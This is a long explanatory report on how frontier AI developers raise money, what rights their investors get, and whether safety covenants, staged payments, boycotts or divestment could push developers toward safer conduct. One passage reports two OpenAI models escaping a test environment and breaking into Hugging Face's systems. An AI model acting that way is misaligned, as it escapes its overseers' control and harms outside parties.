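# Investor conditions and exit rules for frontier AI developers

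## How frontier AI developers raise money and what rights financiers get

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training and running these models takes more computing power than most young companies could pay for from sales, so several developers have relied on outside financiers, the people and institutions that buy their shares, lend to them or fund their data centres. In other industries, some financiers publish a financing policy, which states what conduct they will fund, on what conditions, and when they will stop, as banks have done for coal mining. A policy for AI might require a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders check the results, and it might cut off funding if the developer broke its commitments. A financier's ability to enforce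 such a policy would depend partly on the kind of financing it provides, because different kinds carry different rights.

### Private share sales

A young company mostly raises money through funding rounds, in which it issues new shares and sells them to a small group of buyers, such as venture capital funds and asset managers. The two sides first agree on what the company is worth without the new money (the pre-money valuation). Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. OpenAI's largest round is an example. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), in February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed $30 billion each, at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. The same outlet reports a $122 billion round in March at a valuation of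 $852 billion. Since 730 plus 122 is 852, the February commitments almost certainly made up most of the March round and were not a separate sum.

OpenAI went back to private investors in the autumn. It had received about $11 billion by 6 November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed people cited in a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV (*OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). The buyers included the investment firms Coatue and T. Rowe Price. OpenAI declined to comment. Its rival Anthropic reported raising $65 billion in its last private round, in May 2026, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

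Investors examine a company before putting money into it, a process called due diligence. A fund considering buying shares in OpenAI might read the company's accounts and its contracts with cloud suppliers. The fund could also ask for the results of safety tests on unreleased models, though companies do not have to share these with prospective buyers.

Private investors usually receive preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary (common) stock if the company is sold or closes down. They normally also get regular financial information and a vote on certain large decisions, such as issuing shares that would rank higher still. The investor who leads a round often gets a board seat or the right to send a non-voting observer. Small investors get far fewer of these rights.

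Even large investors got little say over Anthropic's board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, describes the arrangement before the company listed on the stock exchange. The outside investors, who held preferred stock, together elected one of the five directors, and holders of common stock elected another. The other three seats were to pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body without a financial stake in the company.

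A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. As of March 2026, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft 27%, employees 25% and SoftBank 11%, according to the personal site jeanne-s (2026). OpenAI has issued new shares since then, so these percentages will have changed.

Private investors also can't easily sell their shares, because no exchange trades them and the company can often block a transfer. Some holders get around this with a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the shares. Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* cites a Bloomberg report that owners of Anthropic stakes were marketing them in this form before the listing. Buyers typically own part of the vehicle, with no vote at the developer and no right to information from it.

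### Investment by suppliers

Cloud companies and chipmakers invest in the developers that buy from them. Their money often comes in tranches, instalments that the financier releases only when the company meets agreed conditions. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion dependent on milestones (Fortune, 2026). The two sides can agree on any milestone. Revenue is a common choice, and a completed safety evaluation would also work.

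Some of this money returns to the investor as payment for computing. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an account of the public record by Augment, a platform for trading private shares. Anthropic also sells through its suppliers. In 2025, 47% of its revenue came through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa in *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026).

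Even investors this close to the company mostly lack strong formal rights. Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic in early 2025, and court disclosures reported at the time indicated that it had no voting control, board seat or board observer, according to the investment platform Allocations. Amazon's stake is part preferred stock and part convertible notes, whose conversion terms Fortune describes as undisclosed. A convertible note is a loan that can later turn into shares, and until it does, its holder ordinarily has a lender's rights and no vote.

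The pattern continued when Anthropic went public in November 2026 and, alongside the offering, sold about $26 billion of "Class N" shares to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These shares carry no votes except where the law requires them, under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before a public offering. They generally become voting shares when the supplier sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Any influence the suppliers have while they hold the shares comes mainly from providing chips and a sales channel.

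### Loans and leases for data centres

A lender gets interest and repayment but no share in the profits and no vote, so it protects itself through the contract, mainly with covenants. A covenant is a promise whose breach gives the financier stated rights, such as stopping further payments or demanding early repayment. Ordinary covenants concern money. For example, the borrower might promise to deliver its accounts every quarter or keep its debt below a fixed multiple of its earnings. In a safety covenant, the developer might similarly promise to tell the lender of any serious safety incident within three days, and the lender could withhold the next payment if the developer did not report one.

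Often, however, the borrower is a data-centre company or a special purpose vehicle, which uses the loan to buy the buildings and chips and leases them to the developer. Augment mentions an off-balance-sheet chip lease of about $36 billion for Anthropic, meaning that the sum does not appear among Anthropic's own debts. A covenant in such a loan binds whoever signed it, and applies to the developer only if the lease repeats it. The lender's main concern is whether the developer pays the rent.

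News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to computing capacity and infrastructure at about $895.4 billion, of which about $70 billion falls due within twelve months. When Anthropic first published its filing in October, the commitments came to at least $518 billion over ten years, 24 Chasa reported, citing Reuters. It also reported that about 80% of that amount was under contracts that Anthropic could not end or had to pay for whether or not it used the capacity. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, is easier to leave. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side may end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the website Your AI Reference (2026), which relays CNBC's reading of SpaceX's prospectus.

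These commitments resemble debt because the developer must pay on fixed dates, but they are not loans. They are also one reason developers keep returning to investors for more money.

### Public share offerings

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public and lists them on a stock exchange. Buyers receive a prospectus and then the regular reports that securities law requires of listed companies. They normally get one vote per share and, unlike private investors, can sell on any trading day. Ordinary buyers have no individual contract with the company and do not negotiate covenants or a board seat. The company receives their money at once, so they have no later tranches to hold back.

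Voting rights can also give investors less control than they appear to. Anthropic's public shares carry one vote each, but a single share owned by the founders has more voting power than all of them combined on general matters, and the trust elects most of the board.

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which means their directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders can in principle sue directors who ignore that purpose. According to jeanne-s, only shareholders can bring such a suit, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. A large pension fund could easily meet the $2 million threshold, but the suit would be hard to win because courts give directors wide discretion in balancing the two.

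Anthropic's IPO raised about $93.5 billion. xAI reached the public market by merging with SpaceX. In February 2026, it took $3 billion from the Saudi company Humain as part of a $20 billion private round, and Nairametrics reported that Humain's stake would convert into SpaceX shares after the merger. SpaceX then raised $75 billion in its IPO in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors who buy SpaceX shares cannot invest in its AI business separately from its rockets and satellites. OpenAI has postponed its IPO and remains private.

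### Money from a parent company

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta trains its models in-house, so outside investors do not buy stakes in either laboratory. Each company's management decides how much of its profit, which comes largely from advertising, to spend on AI, and can also raise money from outside. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported in June 2026 that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI buildout.

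Shareholders in Alphabet or Meta have the usual rights in a listed company, but these rights apply to the whole group, so an investor cannot finance Google's search engine and withhold money from DeepMind. At Meta, other shareholders' votes have little influence because the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds about 60% of the votes, according to the brokerage Webull. Lenders can attach covenants to their loans, but a company with large profits has less need to accept restrictive ones.

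### New shares and existing shares

Whether a financier's decision deprives a developer of money depends on the market. In the primary market, a company issues new shares or takes out a new loan and receives the money. In the secondary market, investors trade existing securities among themselves, so the money goes to the seller instead of the company.

Anthropic's IPO offered 1,127,000,000 shares. Anthropic issued 1,103,351,354 of them as new shares and received about $91.6 billion before fees. Existing holders sold the other 23,648,646, and Anthropic received nothing from those sales. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares, which adds up to exactly the number existing holders sold. At the offer price of $83, each founder received about $280 million before costs. The price rose by more than 30% on the first day of trading, 19 November.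 A News puts the added market value at roughly $600 billion, none of which went to Anthropic.

Selling Anthropic shares on the exchange doesn't take cash out of the company either, because the buyer pays the seller. But if many holders sell and the price falls, the company must issue more shares to raise the same amount. To raise $10 billion, it needs about 120 million new shares at $83 each, but about 167 million at $60. This matters much more to a company that plans to issue shares soon than to one that doesn't.

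Refusing to buy new shares or make a new loan keeps money from the company if nobody else supplies it. Replacing one financier's money with another's is called capital substitution. OpenAI's autumn round illustrates what happens when substitutes are scarce. NDTV reported that the company first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion while AI share prices were falling. Investors had doubts about returns, not safety, but doubts about safety would have had the same effect on the amount.

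### Staying, leaving and fixing the terms in advance

Investors who dislike a company's conduct can keep their stake and try to change it through talks, votes or public letters, which is known as engagement. For example, a pension fund that owns Alphabet shares might write to the board asking for fuller safety reports on new models, then vote for a shareholder resolution that makes the same request.

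Divestment means selling shares or debt already held because of what the company does. A university endowment would be divesting if it sold its Meta shares because Meta had released a model the endowment considered dangerous. Exclusion is a rule against buying or lending, such as a bank's decision to make no loans to any developer that refuses outside testing. Divestment of shares takes place in the secondary market. Exclusion can apply in both markets, but it withholds money from a developer only in the primary market.

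An exit rule states in advance what event ends the financing, how much warning the company gets, and how it can regain the financing. For example, a lender and a developer might agree that the lender will stop paying out tranches if the developer releases a model without the agreed tests. The developer would have 60 days to correct the breach, and payments would resume once an outside laboratory confirmed the correction. The laboratory's role is called independent monitoring, which means that a body the company does not control checks its compliance. The 90-day clause between Anthropic and SpaceX sets a warning period, but as reported it does not tie termination to a particular event or provide a way to restore the agreement.

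Lenders and investors who pay in tranches can write exit rules into their contracts. An investor who buys listed shares on an exchange has no such contract. They can publish an exit rule, but can follow it only by selling their shares to someone else.

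## The case for attaching safety conditions to investment

Some investors and researchers argue that financiers could make frontier AI developers safer by setting conditions before they pay. A developer that wants $10 billion next month has a strong reason to answer questions and make promises. That reason weakens once it has the money, especially if the financier can't return the shares it bought. On this view, financiers should ask for information first, write safety promises into the contract, and pay in tranches so that some money is still unpaid if the developer breaks a promise.

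Supporters often present safety conditions as ordinary financial prudence. Angelo Calvello, a pension trustee and columnist for Institutional Investor, made this argument after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He points out that pension funds demand covenants and audited accounts from borrowers, but few ask AI developers comparable questions about safety. He thinks a trustee who fails to ask about a foreseeable and material risk may breach a legal duty to the fund's members.

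### What due diligence could change

Outside investors know less about a company than its managers do. Due diligence reduces that gap, and *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that it could also change how companies develop AI. The paper divides due diligence into financial, legal, operational, technical and market types. Safety questions would mostly be operational (how the company manages risk and protects its systems) or technical (how its models perform).

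Tomei and colleagues call due diligence "both a carrot and a stick", because investors reward companies that combine low risk with attractive returns. They express the value of an investment with a formula:

Risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

An investor that dislikes uncertainty might value an investment at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the average return it expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation, or how widely possible returns spread around that average, and λ is how strongly it dislikes uncertainty. If λ is 0.5 and the investor expects a return of $12 billion with a standard deviation of $6 billion, it values the investment at $9 billion. If outside safety tests reduced the standard deviation to $4 billion, the value would rise to $10 billion, so the developer would have a financial reason to allow the tests.

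However, Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) normally covers only the investor's own returns. If a model helps criminals attack a hospital, the hospital may lose a lot of money and the investor very little. Tomei and colleagues also say λ is low during periods of AI hype. Investors then care less about risk, so the incentive to test is weakest when developers can raise money most easily.

Their example of due diligence is BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. They write that investors pressed BP to disclose its liabilities, that its safety procedures improved, and that it put $5 billion a year into moving towards renewable energy. But the investors applied this pressure after the accident, when BP had already lost 55% of its market value. BP also faced $65 billion in clean-up and legal costs, which alone could explain the improvements. The case therefore provides little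 evidence on whether questions asked before an investment prevent accidents.

Tomei and colleagues also estimate how much investment could carry such conditions. Hedge funds, private equity firms, sovereign wealth funds and US pension funds together manage about $33 trillion, and 1% of that is $330 billion. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave $46 million to AI safety in 2023. They concede that the two sums aren't comparable. A developer that accepted safety conditions would still spend most of the investment on chips and staff, not on the safety research that a grant would fund.

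### From a written standard to a stopped payment

The process starts with a written standard of what the financier expects from the developer. A standard such as "develop AI responsibly" is too vague to enforce. A usable one might require the developer to have an outside laboratory test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to wait for the results before releasing the model.

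Venture capital funds have already tried a voluntary standard. In November 2023, Responsible Innovation Labs, a non-profit coalition of investors and technology executives, published commitments for startups and the funds that back them. Ben's Bites' *Responsible Innovation Lab* lists five commitments: get the organisation's support for responsible AI, be transparent, forecast risks and benefits, audit and test products, and keep improving them. According to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023), an earlier draft asked funds to consider the commitments during due diligence and encourage their portfolio companies to do the same. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler expected signatories to ask startups for detailed testing plans and evidence of red-teaming, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses.

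Venture capital firms' commitments on responsible AI are not binding. Thirty-five funds signed at first, and InvestmentNews' *Top VC firms pledge responsible strategy on AI startups* reported that the funds and startups would have to enforce the standard themselves. Lowenstein Sandler later counted over 100 signatories. Any of them could fund a company that skipped its safety tests without breaching a contract. By contrast, banks that follow the Equator Principles write environmental conditions into their loans for large projects.

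The commitments were also meant for small companies. Lauren Wagner, an adviser to the coalition, told Fortune (2023) that early-stage companies lacked the responsible-AI teams that big companies had. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the work, according to Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview*, but their endorsement did not commit either developer to accept conditions on its own funding.

With a standard in hand, the financier can ask the developer how it meets it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose three questions for everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI. They suggest that pension funds, asset managers and sovereign wealth funds put them to the companies they own, as due diligence:

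- Who inside the company can stop a model's training or release, and who answers for the decision to go ahead?
- Who outside the company checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

An adequate answer must contain a named person, a date and a number that someone else can measure. It must also describe a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that it has done neither. "Our safety committee reviews every release" would fail. A better answer would be that a named executive has been able to stop any release since 1 March, has reviewed 14 and has stopped one. To answer the third question, a developer would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

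Rosenbacke and colleagues want investors to publish which companies have answered the questions and to vote accordingly. Even holders of listed shares can do this. They do not claim to have shown that the questions make developers safer, and three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

Many asset owners would struggle to judge the answers. The investor network VentureESG spoke to 26 large institutions that invest in venture capital funds, and described the results in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*. Three in four saw significant long-term investment risk in the harms that AI and data technology cause to others. Only 19% thought they had enough expertise to develop a responsible investment approach in this area. The institutions tended to rely on venture fund managers, while recognising that they could not evaluate those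 managers properly.

A developer's good answers in due diligence do not bind it later, so the parties have to write the important ones into the contract as covenants or conditions for paying a tranche. They also need to define each trigger. For example, they could define a "serious safety incident" as a model gaining access to an outside computer system without permission. A columnist for Institutional Investor writes that no standard covenant covers a system doing something its developers did not intend.

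There also appears to be no public example of a frontier developer accepting a safety covenant from a financier, though one could exist in a private contract, since companies usually keep these confidential. Supporters therefore cannot yet point to a case in which a developer broke such a covenant and lost money.

The contract must also specify who monitors compliance, what they may see and who pays them. If the monitor finds a breach, the financier sends the developer a written notice identifying the broken promise. The developer can dispute the finding or use an agreed period to fix the breach. It could submit a late incident report in a day, but completing a missing safety test might take weeks.

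Some breaches can't be repaired. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other people can copy them, and the developer can't get the copies back. An investor worried about this needs a condition that applies before publication, such as a requirement that the developer give 30 days' notice and share the test results.

If the developer breaches a safety condition and doesn't fix the breach in time, the investor withholds the next tranche. The timing of the tranches matters because an investor in shares usually cannot demand back money it has already paid. If it pays the last tranche in June, it has nothing left to withhold when the developer releases a more dangerous model in September.

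### Amazon's staged payments

Staged payment is already common in AI finance. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and April 2026, according to the investment research firm Zacks. The two companies then expanded their partnership, and Amazon agreed to invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, depending on commercial milestones.

Amazon's filings show some of the payments. It bought $1.3 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes in the second quarter of 2025 and planned to invest another $1.4 billion in the fourth quarter, according to a summary by Game Industry Library (2025). Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US securities regulator for January to March, records that it converted some of its notes into non-voting preferred stock. Amazon then bought $10 billion of the same kind of stock between April and June, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon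 (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. That was $5 billion more than the immediate payment announced in April. Anthropic may have met a milestone, or Amazon may have bought the extra shares separately, for example in Anthropic's May funding round.

The January to March report, quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), gives more detail on Amazon's deal with OpenAI. Amazon committed $50 billion in February and paid $15 billion of it in the first quarter. It must pay the other $35 billion when OpenAI meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares in the United States, whichever happens first, though it may choose to pay earlier. Calcbench cites a *Financial Times* report that the milestone is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

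If that report is right, the companies agreed on a milestone that is much harder to define than a completed safety test. The milestone would also reward OpenAI for making its models more capable, whether or not they were safe. A safety condition with the same alternative trigger would lapse when the developer listed its shares, because the money would then be due even if the developer had not done the tests.

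Amazon might also be reluctant to withhold money from Anthropic. At the end of March, Amazon valued its Anthropic preferred stock at $32.0 billion and its Anthropic notes at $42.2 billion. The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* attributes about $16.8 billion of Amazon's $39.8 billion pre-tax income that quarter to gains on this investment. If withholding a $5 billion tranche reduced the value of Amazon's stake by 10%, Amazon would lose about $7.4 billion on paper.

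### A $10 billion example

Suppose a group of pension funds agrees to invest $10 billion in a developer. The developer has a billion shares and spends $1 billion a month more than it earns. The funds will pay four tranches of $2.5 billion, six months apart, at a fixed price of $100 a share. Each tranche has a condition:

| Tranche | What the developer must do first |
|---|---|
| 1 | Name an executive who can stop any release |
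| 2 | Let an outside laboratory test its current model |
| 3 | Have the laboratory test each new model before release |
| 4 | Show outside observers that it can shut down all its AI agents |

The developer meets the first two conditions, and the funds pay $5 billion for 50 million shares. It then releases a new model without the laboratory's tests because a rival is about to release one. The laboratory tells the funds, which give the developer 60 days to withdraw the model and complete the tests. The developer refuses, and the funds cancel the remaining $5 billion.

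What each side loses depends on whether other investors will replace the money, and at what price:

| Other investors offer | Developer | Pension funds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lacks $5 billion, or five months of spending | Own 50 million shares in a company that is short of cash |
| $80 a share | Must issue 62.5 million shares to raise $5 billion, instead of 50 million | Lose $1 billion on the shares they own, but avoid paying $5 billion for shares now worth $4 billion |
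| $150 a share | Has to issue only 33.3 million shares to raise $5 billion | Gain $2.5 billion on the shares they own, but miss the same gain on the 50 million they didn't buy |

The developer will compare these losses with the cost of keeping its promise. Suppose that withdrawing the model for 60 days would cost it $2 billion in sales. If nobody else will invest, it will probably withdraw the model, since it needs the $5 billion. If it would lose only the extra 12.5 million shares, worth $1 billion at $80 each, breaking the promise is cheaper.

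At $150 a share, the developer is better off without the funds' money, because it can sell the same shares to someone else for more. The funds could protect themselves by requiring the developer to give them extra shares after a breach. This penalty would cost the other shareholders more as the share price rose. The funds could instead keep the right to buy the remaining shares at $100, but using it would mean financing a developer that had broken its promise.

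At $80, the funds instead save $1 billion by cancelling, so they have a reason to use a minor breach as an excuse to leave. The repair period and the laboratory's independent findings protect the developer from this.

The amount also has to be large for the company. For Anthropic, $5 billion would cover less than one month of the computing and infrastructure commitments due over the next year.

### Losing the deal to a less demanding investor

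An investor that asks for safety conditions may lose its place to one that doesn't. When Responsible Innovation Labs published its commitments, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen responded "Absolutely not", according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023). Ben's Bites reported that people on X mocked the list of signatories as investors to avoid. Neither source reports that a signatory lost a deal, but the reactions suggest that some investors would use a rival's safety conditions to win business. This is easiest when a developer has more willing investors than it needs.

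Supporters reply that investors should adopt a common standard, so that a developer can't avoid the conditions by going elsewhere. Not every investor has to join, but those who do must control more than the surplus of money on offer. Suppose a developer wants $30 billion and investors are willing to provide $50 billion in total, a surplus of $20 billion. If investors with $15 billion insist on safety tests, the developer can raise all it needs from the other $35 billion. If investors with $25 billion insist, only $25 billion is available without conditions, so the developer must accept the tests, raise less, or attract more money by lowering its share price.

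The surplus can be small even for a leading developer. After OpenAI cut the target for its autumn round, for example, a fairly small group of investors might have been able to negotiate conditions. A single large investor can sometimes do this too if it leads the round, because other investors often buy on the terms it negotiates.

A developer may still refuse the conditions because its competitors haven't accepted them. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that binding stops on training and release should take effect only after a set number of developers have signed. They also want cloud providers, insurers and customers to insist on independent supervision, so that a developer that refused it would risk losing more than investment. They warn that even then a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a developer that faces an expensive stop could withdraw or move its work abroad.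 They expect unwilling developers to comply only if the law requires it.

Some investors are still working towards shared methods. A Stanford meeting on responsible AI investment brought together participants representing over $4 trillion in capital, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI*. But turning down a profitable investment is much harder than attending a meeting, and a common standard only works if enough signatories are willing to do it.

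### Competition law

A common standard may also create legal problems, because investors compete to fund companies. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the European Union has a similar rule. If ten funds agreed to refuse to fund any developer that lacked outside testing, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott.

A safety purpose wouldn't necessarily protect investors from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the US Supreme Court rejected the argument. In 2024, Texas and other states brought an antitrust suit over climate policy against the asset managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production.

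Investors can reduce the antitrust risk by having an independent body write the standard and each deciding separately whether to use it. They should not discuss their bids or promise one another to refuse particular developers. Banks making a joint loan can also negotiate one set of safety covenants for it, since joint lenders ordinarily agree on common terms with the borrower. This is safer than an agreement covering all their loans.

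The standard is easier to abandon when funds decide separately, because a fund that has promised nothing to the others can drop its conditions whenever a developer offers it a good deal. A joint promise to refuse investment in developers that don't meet the conditions would prevent this, but that kind of agreement is the most likely to break competition law. Legislators could avoid the conflict by requiring the same tests of every developer, or by exempting agreements on safety conditions from competition law.

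## The case for refusing to invest and for selling

A safety condition only works as a threat if the investor is prepared to sell when the developer breaks it. Some people would rather investors sold at once or never invested. They argue that a company can answer letters and attend meetings for years without changing anything, but has to respond when investors take their money elsewhere.

If enough investors refuse to buy or hold a company's shares, the price could fall, making it more expensive for the company to raise money. Managers who expect this may change their conduct before anyone sells. A public refusal may also damage the company's standing with employees, customers and legislators, even if its share price doesn't move.

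### How a boycott raises the cost of capital

A company's cost of capital is the return investors demand for holding its securities. If investors expect a share to pay $10 in a year and will buy it for $9.25 today, they demand about 8.1%. If they will pay only $9, they demand 11.1%, and a project that returns 10% is no longer worth financing with new shares.

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modelled how a boycott could lower a firm's share price. In their model, "green" investors refuse to hold shares in polluting firms, while "neutral" investors ignore pollution. Neutral investors must therefore hold more polluting shares than they would like, and they accept the extra risk only at a lower price. A polluting firm can pay a fixed cost to become acceptable to green investors. Its managers want the highest share price, so they pay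 if reform would raise the price by more than it costs.

Schirnhofer (2010), in *The Effect of Tax financed Subsidies on Corporate Behaviour and Green Investment*, sets out the model's equations and its standard numbers. Scaled up, they describe 100 equal investors and 100 firms with one share each, of which 50 pollute. Investors expect each share to pay $10, with a standard deviation of $10. The correlation between clean and polluting shares is 0.5, and reform costs $0.50 a share. The equations then give a simple price for a polluting share:

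Price = 9.625 − 0.75 × s

Here, s is the number of polluting shares each neutral investor has to hold. Without a boycott, 100 investors split 50 shares, so s is 0.5 and the price is $9.25.

Suppose that investors with 10% of the wealth join a boycott. Investors with the other 90% must then hold all 50 polluting shares, so s rises to 0.56 and the price of a polluting share falls by four cents to $9.21. The first firm to reform could sell its share to green investors for about $9.625, a gain of $0.42, but reform costs $0.50, so no firm reforms.

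If investors with 50% of the wealth join, s rises to 1 and the price falls to $8.875. The first firm to reform would gain $0.75, so reform now pays. Each reform leaves neutral investors with fewer polluting shares to hold, which raises the price of the rest. It also gives green investors more reformed shares, so they pay less for the next one. Firms stop reforming when the difference between the two prices shrinks to $0.50, after about 8 of the 50 have reformed.

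| Share of wealth in the boycott | Price of a polluting share | Cost of capital | Polluting firms that reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.25 | 8.1% | 0 of 50 |
| 10% | $9.21 | 8.6% | 0 of 50 |
| 50% | $9.00 | 11.1% | About 8 of 50 |

With these numbers, no firm reforms until the boycott covers 25% of wealth. Heinkel and colleagues estimated that responsible investors held about 10% of funds in 2001, so by their figures the boycott was then too small to change any firm.

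The size of the boycott needed depends heavily on what the boycotters ask for. If reform costs a firm $0.10, even a very small boycott would persuade some firms. If it costs $1, investors holding about 60% of wealth would have to take part. If the same held for AI developers, a boycott could more easily get them to publish their test results than to delay a profitable model for a year.

### Why the effect may be tiny

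Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, accept this mechanism but calculate that it is far too weak to matter. In slides with the same title, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) give an approximate formula for how much a boycott raises the cost of capital of "dirty" firms compared with clean ones:

Increase ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of a safe asset. V is the dirty firms' share of the market's value, γ is the fraction of wealth in the boycott, and ρ is the correlation between clean and dirty shares. Berk and van Binsbergen use a premium of 6%, a dirty share of 27%, 2% of wealth in the boycott and a correlation of 0.93. The result is 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so a firm raising $10 billion would pay about $440,000 more a year.

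With the other figures unchanged, a boycott by 10% of wealth adds about 2.4 basis points, or $2.4 million a year on $10 billion. A boycott by 50% adds about 22 basis points, or $22 million. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that responsible investors would need over 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

These results are much smaller than those of Heinkel and colleagues, largely because of the correlation between clean and dirty shares. If the two usually rise and fall together, an investor loses little by holding more of one and less of the other, so a small discount is enough to attract buyers. The last term of the formula is 0.75 at a correlation of 0.5, but only 0.14 at 0.93.

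Berk and van Binsbergen also studied companies that entered or left the FTSE4Good US index, which selects companies on social and environmental grounds. They estimated that entry raised a company's share price by 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

Teoh, Welch and Wazzan reached a similar result in an earlier study of the boycott of apartheid South Africa, *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (1999). They examined share prices around announcements that companies were leaving the country or that investors and legislators were pressing them to leave. They found little discernible effect on companies and banks with South African operations, or on South Africa's own financial markets. They suggest that the boycott mainly moved shares from investors who cared to investors who didn't.

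All this evidence concerns listed shares, which have many potential buyers. A private developer that needs tens of billions of dollars at once has far fewer potential buyers for its shares, and OpenAI had to lower its target and its price in autumn 2026. Lending may be different too. Shiva Rajgopal, quoted in Columbia Business School's *Does Divesting Sin Stocks Really Hurt Targeted Companies*, argues that investors with ethical concerns are more likely to affect a company through its debt, because debt markets are smaller and harder to trade in.

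Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that refusing new money would achieve much either, since other investors will normally finance a profitable project. They see more value in funding useful projects that would not otherwise happen because they lose money. On this reasoning, an investor worried about AI might do more good by funding an unprofitable safety laboratory than by staying out of OpenAI's next funding round.

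### Public stigma

Campaigners can reply that a low share price was never the main aim. When Stanford University decided to divest from coal, it publicly called coal one of the most carbon-intensive ways to generate energy. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment*, campaigns like this let groups show their displeasure credibly, although most are too small to affect prices much.

A well-known university or pension fund can put public pressure on an AI developer by selling even a small holding. Suppose it sold its Alphabet shares and said publicly that it did so because Google DeepMind had released a model without adequate tests. The sale would barely affect Alphabet's finances, but researchers might become less willing to work at Google DeepMind, and legislators might take the complaint more seriously.

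The political effect of divestment is hard to measure. The US Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986, after years of campaigning for divestment. The campaign may have helped to win votes for sanctions, even though Teoh and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on share prices. But many people were also protesting against apartheid in other ways, so the timing alone can't show how much divestment contributed.

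### Leaving compared with voting

An investor who sells also gives up the right to vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares selling with voting in a model where each firm can pay to stop causing harm. Some investors in the model are "socially responsible", meaning that they give some weight to other people's losses when they decide.

They illustrate the difference with the chemical company DuPont, which could have burned polluting waste for $19 million and prevented $350 million of harm. Someone with $500,000 spread across the US stock market owns about one hundred-millionth of it, so burning the waste would cost that person $0.19. A shareholder who would give up $0.19 for a social gain of $331 million votes for burning. If most shareholders vote that way, the company burns the waste and all shareholders share the cost, including those who voted against it.

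Leaving requires much more commitment. An investor who avoids dirty firms accepts a lower return, while the firms' other shareholders keep theirs. If every firm faced DuPont's choice, nobody would leave unless some investors were willing to give up $0.19 for a social gain of only about $4.70. If some investors leave, others buy part of what they sell. In the model, a boycott by 10% of investors lowers a firm's value by only a tenth of the cost of cleaning up.

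Broccardo and colleagues favour voting when most investors care even slightly about others. But they assume shareholders can hold a binding vote, which is unrealistic at several AI developers. Anthropic's founders can outvote all its public shareholders on general matters, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes. If the people who control the votes oppose a safety measure, other shareholders lose little influence by leaving. In their model, leaving does at least as well as voting when most investors are purely selfish and the harm exceeds the cost of preventing it, although it never achieves the best result.

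A large investor's departure can matter more if others follow. Broccardo and colleagues use Norway's sovereign wealth fund as an example. If the most responsible investors would bear most of the cost of cleaning up, the fund's exit could persuade all of them to leave too. Otherwise, it would have little effect. The model assumes that investors announce their decisions and can commit to them, and leaving is less effective when they don't announce them or can't commit.

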